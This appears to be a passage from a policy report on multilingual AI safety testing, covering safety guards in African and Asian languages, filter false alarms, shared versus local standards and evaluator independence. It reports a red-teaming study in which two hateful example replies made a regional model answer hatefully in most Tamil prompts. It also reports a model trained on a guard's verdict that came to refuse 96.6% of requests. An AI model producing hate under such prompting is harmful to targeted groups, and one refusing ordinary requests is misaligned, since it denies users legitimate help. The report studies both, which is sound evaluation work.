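Some newer guards accept written rules along with the text they screen, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. UbuntuGuard tests whether this works with African rules and languages. Abdullahi and colleagues started with some of the English questions from a Google project, for which 155 experts had written 8,091 questions in seven languages. The experts were from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, and included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.

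For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules suited to the country and topic. Other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. In a Nigerian example, a user asks about becoming a pastor because pastors seem rich. The rules forbid presenting the work as a way to get rich quickly. In the conversation that breaks them, the chatbot suggests that the user start a ministry, which "can be a lucrative venture".

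Google Translate produced the African-language versions. Four volunteers each checked 20 translations in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, and the researchers used the volunteers' judgements to set a minimum score for an automatic quality check. The final test has 2,307 items in ten languages, but only 39 are in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda.

The researchers tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models with the rules and conversations in English, with English rules and African-language conversations, and with both in the African language. These are some of the F1 scores:

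| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

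For each question, the researchers made one conversation that breaks a rule and one that doesn't, so about half of the conversations should break a rule. A guard that rejected every conversation would score about 67, which is roughly what CultureGuard scores in the last column. Scores near or below 67 are therefore no evidence that a guard can apply the rules.

The first four guards in the table have fixed harm categories and were not built to apply new rules. Overselling a career as a pastor falls outside the usual categories, so their scores are low partly because the test doesn't match their purpose. Losses outside English are more informative for DynaGuard and the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which were designed to read a policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one when everything was in an African language, so a buyer can't assume a bigger guard is safer.

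For 11 of the 15 models, English rules worked better than translated ones. This suggests that local experts should decide what the rules say, but operators should also try giving the guard an English version. The quality of the translations may partly explain the difference. Before the researchers removed poor items, the Igbo conversations averaged 92 out of 100 for quality and the Igbo rules only 43. Rules originally written by Igbo speakers might have worked better.

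GPT-5's role also limits what the test shows about local control. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, argues that adding a language to a dataset gives its speakers no say over what counts as a working system. Olofsson cites UbuntuGuard in support of better safety tests for Africa, but UbuntuGuard's experts supplied only the questions, and GPT-5, an American model, wrote the rules. The method would come closer to what Olofsson wants if the experts also wrote or approved the rules. They might remove some of GPT-5's rules.

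### Regional models

Another option is a model built for a region's languages. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, tested two of them, SEA-LION v2 and SeaLLM v3, in the languages of Singapore. They gave each model hateful statements and measured how often its replies were hateful too. In some runs, they first showed it two examples of hateful replies.

| Model | English, no examples | Tamil, no examples | English, two examples | Tamil, two examples |
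|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v2 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 58.4% |
| SeaLLM v3 | 2.9% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

With no examples, SEA-LION did better than Llama in Tamil. But two hateful examples made most of its Tamil replies hateful, and in Chinese the rate reached 61.5%. An ordinary user would probably get safe replies from SEA-LION, but an attacker could easily undo its safeguards. GPT-4o mini graded all the replies, including its own, though its lead is too large for a slight bias to explain. Newer versions of the regional models may do better.

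Regional training seems to work better for filters than for chatbots. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6 at telling harmful from harmless prompts, the best result of any open model in the AfriGuard test. But its own answers in those languages scored only 55.1 for safety, compared with 96.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. An African health service might therefore do best with a regional model as the filter and a stronger general-purpose model to write the answers.

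A regional filter can also be small enough for an organisation with little computing power to run. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters that was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. For Singapore, Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, which was trained on local harm categories and Singlish, the local form of English. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and adding naively translated training data made it less effective.

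### Harmless speech that filters block

A filter can raise its detection rate by blocking more messages of every kind. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 90 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the messages it blocks are harmless.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measures both errors in 11 languages, with test sentences that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech, for example because they quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The hateful ones contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The paper tests five systems, including the largest Qwen3Guard in loose mode and PolyGuard:

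| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

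These rates would be much lower for everyday conversation, because the harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult. The guards were also built to screen requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells moderation systems, but they used public models and test sets and have released their results.

The Hindi figures show why testers must report both false alarms and missed hate. Both guards often fail to recognise hate in Hindi, yet they would seem to treat Hindi speakers best if testers reported only false alarms. This case is not unusual, since many people write Hindi in Latin script online.

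The paper concludes that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers most and protects them poorly. The evidence for poor protection is strong, but the evidence that it silences them more than others is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6 percentage points between the highest and lowest of its 11 false-alarm rates, and the observed gap was 12.3. For missed hate, the gap was 39.3 points, far above the 12.7 expected by chance. Qwen3Guard's results follow the same pattern. In this test, each guard blocked harmless speech at similar rates across languages but missed much more hate in some languages than in others.

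Other tests do show uneven false alarms. In the AfriGuard test, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm in African languages, while the other guards more often flagged harmless prompts. Speakers of a dialect can also face more false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural* cites a 2019 study by Sap and others in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English.

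Adjusting the filter's threshold won't solve the problem in Arabic. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence picked at random, PolyGuard scores the hateful one higher 87% of the time in English but only 59% in Arabic. Guessing would achieve 50% in either language. Because the Arabic scores overlap so much, a stricter threshold blocks many more harmless sentences for every extra hateful one it catches. A larger guard may not help either. On the same measure, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 81% across nine languages, compared with 65% for the smallest, but the gain in Arabic was only from 55% to 59%, and there was none in romanised Hindi. Arabic speakers separated the same sentences well, so the guards probably need better Arabic examples.

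False alarms can also spread from a filter into a model. The Qwen team trained a small model with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward. A second guard model, WildGuard, then rated all of its answers safe, but the model refused 96.6% of requests, up from 12.9%. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers both, the model must have refused well over half of the harmless ones. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of answers safe. A stricter judge rated 86.5% of them safe. A developer who used a guard that works poorly in Arabic as the reward could teach its mistakes to the model.

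### What countries can share

| Mitigation | Languages covered | Local data needed | Evidence of effect | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training in English | 17 tested | None | Large drop in toxic text, limited transfer for refusals | Not measured |
| Safety training in several languages | Those in the training data | Prompts and answers that native speakers have checked | F1 up from 75.5 to 86.8 for one model in ten African languages | No separate figure |
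| Translation before screening | Any with a good translator | None for the filter | Better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages | No figure |
| PolyGuard | 17 | Mostly machine translations | F1 of 87.1 on its makers' test | Flags 57–69% of harmless sentences that resemble hate |
| Qwen3Guard (largest) | 119 claimed | Examples mostly in 13 languages | F1 of 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic on toxic prompts, in strict mode | Flags 20–31% of the same sentences in loose mode |
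| Guards that read a policy | Ten African languages tested | Local rules | Best guard scores 97.3 in English and 84.9 on African-language conversations | No separate figure |
| Regional models | Those of one region | Local text and safety examples | Good as filters, mixed as chatbots | Rarely measured |

Countries can share training methods, software and English preference data as they are, provided that each country tests the result in its own languages. They can also share rules on harms they define in the same way. For example, a rule against helping someone make a nerve agent needs careful translation but does not need to be adapted for each country.

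Rules on religion, caste or political speech need local authors, even where countries share a language. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same Swahili examples to teach a guard the language but give it different rules. Thresholds also need local adjustment. One toxicity classifier in *Harm Is Behavioural* typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass most of the French sentences and block most of the Portuguese ones.

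The local contribution can be small. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of harmless messages in most languages, then according to calculations in the same paper, about 200 harmless test prompts per language would usually be enough to reveal one language where the rate is 20%, and about 800 to reveal one where it is 15%. Testing how often the filter misses harmful messages requires a separate set of harmful prompts of similar size. A country with little money for AI safety could therefore start with 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that native speakers have written or checked.

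## Who sets the common standard, and what is left to each country

A country that writes 400 test prompts of its own has to decide what counts as a failure. If it uses its own definitions of harm, other governments may struggle to interpret the results. If it borrows definitions from abroad, the test may pass a model that the country's citizens consider dangerous.

### Three positions

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to adopt shared technical standards, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count* quotes his warning that a patchwork of rules would raise costs, weaken safety and widen divides. With one standard, countries could rely on each other's tests, developers would pay for testing once,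 and attackers could not look for the place with the weakest requirements. Rivals also have an interest in a common standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues), a research agenda with Chinese and American contributors, points out that Boeing and Airbus compete but still share safety information.

Supporters of local definition care most about legitimacy. Olofsson asks who decides what it means for a system to "work" in a language, and who bears the consequences when it fails. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that African evaluators can't determine what counts as harm where they live if institutions elsewhere write the framework. Supporters also want tests that fit local needs. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026)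 gives the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries. A health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian patients ask. None of these writers wants every country to test alone, and Adan and colleagues want African institutions to lead parts of joint tests.

A layered arrangement would have common methods and a common minimum for the most severe risks, with local modules for everything else. MLCommons' plan to adapt its 12 hazard categories region by region is a step toward this. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, Schlaepfer (2026) comes close to it by proposing that governments add checks for language-specific weaknesses to pre-release model tests. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has called for more exchange between countries on risk assessment while saying that states could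 monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The layered arrangement works only if countries can agree on what belongs in the common part. Developers may also treat the common part as the real test and the local modules as optional.

### Which harms countries can agree on

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives some idea of what a common standard might cover. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, Anthropic and OpenAI. They grouped their research priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents, openly released models, and loss of control. None of these areas is devoted to hate speech, religion or political content.

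This is only moderate evidence of what governments would accept, because the contributors were mostly technical specialists and left policy research out of their scope. They may have omitted hate speech because it did not fit the topic, not because they disagreed about it. They also note that research has yet to produce agreed risk thresholds. Two governments that both fear biological weapons can still disagree about how much help a model would have to give before the risk is unacceptable.

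For many harms, countries could share a rule or a method even though the test items have to differ:

| Harm | What countries could share | What each country would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The rule, the questions and the grading criteria | Translation and checks of safeguards in its languages |
| Breaking into computers | The rule, the target software and the automatic check | Instructions in its languages |
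| Child sexual abuse material | The rule and detection tools | Local slang and code words |
| Fraud | The rule | Local scams, such as *jeonse* fraud |
| Hate | Ways of measuring missed hate and false alarms | Targeted groups, insults and legal limits |
| Copyright | The method | Its own law |
| Criticism of a government or religion | A measure of how often models refuse | A decision on whether they should |

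Severe cases within a local category may also belong in the common part. Olofsson cites an investigation by the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove before Kenya's 2022 elections, in which Facebook approved advertisements in Swahili calling for ethnic violence and beheadings. Hardly any government would defend such advertisements, so the rule against them could be universal, but testing it in Kenya requires people who know Swahili and Kenyan politics.

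Better information will not resolve the disagreement in the last row of the table. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the agenda, describes human disagreement about how AI should behave as "fundamentally unsolvable". It suggests managing this disagreement with procedures that people already accept, such as voting. That may work within a country that holds free elections, but it helps less when the government that sets the rules also wants to suppress its critics.

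### Local context and censorship

A government that decides what counts as harm can include dissent. China's national standard, which has items on separatism and the national image, is the clearest documented case.

Elected governments object to political answers too. In February 2024 an Indian minister said Google's Gemini had broken Indian rules in answering whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that the chatbot was not always reliable on political topics. The following month his ministry told companies to get permission before offering unreliable models to the public, but dropped that requirement two weeks later.

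A layered standard could make such demands look like safety requirements. For example, two models might be tested on a common module and a local module, with half of the local prompts asking for criticism of the government, which the local rules treat as harmful.

| Invented scores | Common module | Local module | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which criticises the government on request | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
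| Model B, which refuses | 90% | 98% | 94% |

A foreign buyer who saw only the averages would choose model B, although it did worse on the harms that both countries recognise.

Separate scores would prevent this mistake. The country could still run its local module, but its political rules would not affect the international result. The common module could also include harmless political questions and report how often each model declines them, so that censorship would show up as over-refusal. Even the Chinese standard requires some questions on politics and history that a model should answer, though the Chinese side decides which answers are acceptable.

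Human rights law offers a way to decide which local rules deserve international recognition. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits on expression only if a law provides for them and they are necessary for aims such as national security, public order or the rights of others. A module on incitement to ethnic violence would pass that test more easily than one on the national image. But governments often interpret "national security" and "public order" broadly enough to cover criticism of themselves, and China has signed but not ratified the covenant.

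It would also help if someone other than the government wrote the local module. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluations at arm's length from AI companies, organised by groups that include human rights organisations and public-interest technologists. But they also count regulators and government safety institutes among the organisers, so their proposal protects evaluators from companies better than from the state. Adan and colleagues likewise define independence as freedom from undue influence by developers and by organisations that supply computing power or other resources. By that definition, an institute with its own computers could count as independent even if a minister approved its questions.

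A government can impose censorship through its own laws whatever an international test measures, so dropping local modules would not prevent it. But the government can't make other countries call the result safety unless they agree to a score that combines local and international results. The censorship objection is therefore strong against adding local results to an international safety rating, but much weaker against reporting them separately.

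### Who pays for hundreds of languages

Schlaepfer argues that market forces have not directed enough investment to low-resource languages and are unlikely to do so. Tests in these languages can also cost more to run, because developers usually charge by the token and the same content takes more tokens in many of them than in English.

Neither Schlaepfer nor Bhatia and colleagues estimate the total cost, but the grading time can be roughly estimated from the governments' ten-language test. A full set had 699 prompts, so two models produced 1,398 answers per language. If a person needed three minutes to grade each answer, one language would take about 70 hours. For 200 languages, that is about 14,000 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work for one person. Grading ten models a year would require about 39 full-time people.

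That expense is small for a large AI company but heavy for a small institute. The amount leaves out translation, project management and second opinions on difficult answers. Biological or chemical tests also need experts whose time costs far more. For many languages, finding qualified graders may be harder than paying them.

Schlaepfer considers it impractical for every country to start its own programme and wants language communities to pool their needs across borders. Governments could make investment in their languages a condition of public contracts. They could also require commitments on performance and safety from developers who want to use the collections of archives and public broadcasters. These conditions should work well for Hindi, which has a huge market. A community of 50,000 speakers with few written records has little to bargain with, so it would depend on regional partners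 or a common fund. Olofsson mentions proposals for a Multilingual AI Fund.

Developers could pay into such a fund without choosing who does the testing. Bhatia and colleagues note that some companies already give researchers special access but choose the evaluators themselves. The source of the money can therefore affect who is able to test a model.

### Coverage and control

According to Olofsson, most governments and companies treat the language gap only as a problem of coverage. They add languages, datasets and benchmarks, but the people who speak those languages rarely control how the data is collected or used. Olofsson contrasts this with Masakhane, a network of over 2,000 African researchers who want communities to own the data that represents them.

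Coverage still matters. Control over a test is of little use to Wolof speakers if no model can answer in Wolof. But a long list of supported languages doesn't reveal who could repeat a test, change its questions or publish an unwelcome result. Adan and colleagues examine this with a framework of four dimensions:

- Power is divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models.
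- Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, including how long they last and who may withdraw them.
- Adequacy is whether a test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence is whether evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

Someone who contributes questions to a test has some influence over its content, but only partial authority over its design if someone else defines the harms and writes the scoring rules.

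The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found over 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and included 12 projects. Three researchers classified every project separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-language joint test | External | External | None |
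| Joint test of agents | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of herbal medicine | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura, questions on science and truthfulness | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
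| Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None used | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, a language model | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |

Adan and colleagues call the first four "extractive collaboration", because African participants supplied data, labour or some of the tasks for tests that others controlled. In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries provided scans and ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images. The analysis ran in Spain on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of powerful computers does not explain the division of work.

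The next five are "dependent innovation". African teams designed these projects but did not control the resources to run or continue them. IrokoBench, for instance, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. The last three are "constrained independence", in which African teams had at least partial control of both design and resources but little money to expand. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation grant.

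No project with African design but external infrastructure reached more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some classifications are also debatable. Their rules treat a provider's free credits as partial control of infrastructure. They applied this rule to Lelapa, which used Microsoft's credits, but classified AfroBench and IrokoBench as externally controlled even though both also used credits. Reclassifying those two projects would move them to another group, but their independence would still be only partial.

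### Who ran the models in the joint tests

Scarcity in Africa might explain these patterns. To check, Adan and colleagues also recorded what each government institute did in the three joint exercises. Each count below is out of the exercises in which the institute has a recorded role:

| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
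| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| Korea | 1 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models. Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the ten-language test. For the test of agents, it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the software tools they required. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. Four institutes that did not lead contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them with no record of running models.

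Canada has no record of running models either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that, because of how joint tests are organised, even rich countries can take part without having authority over them. The published reports don't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a task missing from a report may still have been done.

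Adan and colleagues also observe that the LLM judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the institutes best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the judges. They don't claim that this division of authority caused the errors. The earlier exercise is a reason for caution about that explanation, because the judge's verdicts there differed from people's most often in Japanese, even though Japan helped to lead the exercise and ran its own tests.

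The researchers want each participant in a joint test to lead at least one harm category or group of tasks, including its scoring. They also want participants to have several years of direct access to the models, the right to publish separately, and permission to keep the datasets and tools they helped build. By these criteria, Kenya's position in the agent test was mixed. It contributed tasks and was credited as a co-author, but it had no documented right to rerun the test.

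Their evidence supports these proposals as a way to make institutes more independent. It doesn't show that more independent institutes find more harm, because nobody compared tests with different degrees of local control. Wider local control could also make results harder to compare, as the mismatched English scores in the pilot exercise showed. If Kenya and Canada run the models themselves, all the institutes will need common software and settings, which is a good reason to share methods even where the content is local.

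### What has been agreed

Few binding rules deal with how well AI systems work in different languages. Olofsson points out that the EU's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to work equally well in all the languages of the people they serve. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which 13 countries and organisations had signed by April 2026, doesn't address this either. China's standard comes closer because its test questions must cover every language a service supports, but that doesn't require the service to perform equally well in each.

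The first Singapore Consensus, from a meeting in April 2025, had no research priority on languages and mentioned them only as one reason why developers find it hard to filter training data from the internet. The 2026 version added one, "Developing benchmarks that evaluate the safety properties of AI systems across many languages", which cites the MultiJail study from 2023. Neither version is binding, so the new priority remains a recommendation to researchers and funders. The contributors to the first took part in an individual capacity, and the second describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document.

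Companies committed to more under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026. According to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. One of the two commitments is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The Sunday Guardian reports that companies will work together on flexible tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages and regions.

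The commitments are voluntary, and Bhatia and colleagues worry that they will become a box-checking exercise. The wording concerns how well models perform in different languages and does not single out safety, so a company could satisfy it with a general-knowledge test in Hindi and never check whether its safeguards work there. This emphasis fits the summits' shift from extreme risks in 2023 to adoption and development by the New Delhi summit, which Singh describes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*.

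There are some signs of follow-up on the commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders all signed them, published its proposals for multilingual tests five months later, and Anthropic has reported its combined safety figure for seven languages. The commitments may not have caused either step. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consult what has improved.

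The UN's process includes far more countries. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, began in Geneva five days later. The report covers seven areas, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. None has language in its title, though one concerns cultural and individual flourishing. The report gives examples of language failures, such as the antibiotics mistranslation that Orembo cites. The panel published the summary in the six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

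Neither the report nor the Dialogue binds governments or companies. Before the Dialogue, Schlaepfer called its draft programme predictably generic and wrote that delegates should use the meeting to build alliances, since it was not the place to negotiate with developers. The panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, which gives supporters of multilingual testing another opportunity to argue for it.

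### The newest proposals

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists as signatories four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, greater accountability, and better sharing of information and early warnings.

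The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Sierra Leone took part in the talks, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but no African country is on the list of signatories.

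Two weeks later, at a conference in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management". Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he also wants independent and credible oversight to back it. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight as a first step. This resembles the common part of a layered arrangement, but the request does not bind any government. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI.

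None of these news reports mentions language in connection with either proposal. This suggests that language was not a main theme of either one, though a short article could easily leave out a clause on languages.

Al Bayan reports that the Paris Call's signatories intend to publish non-sensitive results in a single format. When they work out the details, they could include a separate entry for each language, with the number of prompts and how the graders checked them. A missing Swahili result would then at least be visible.
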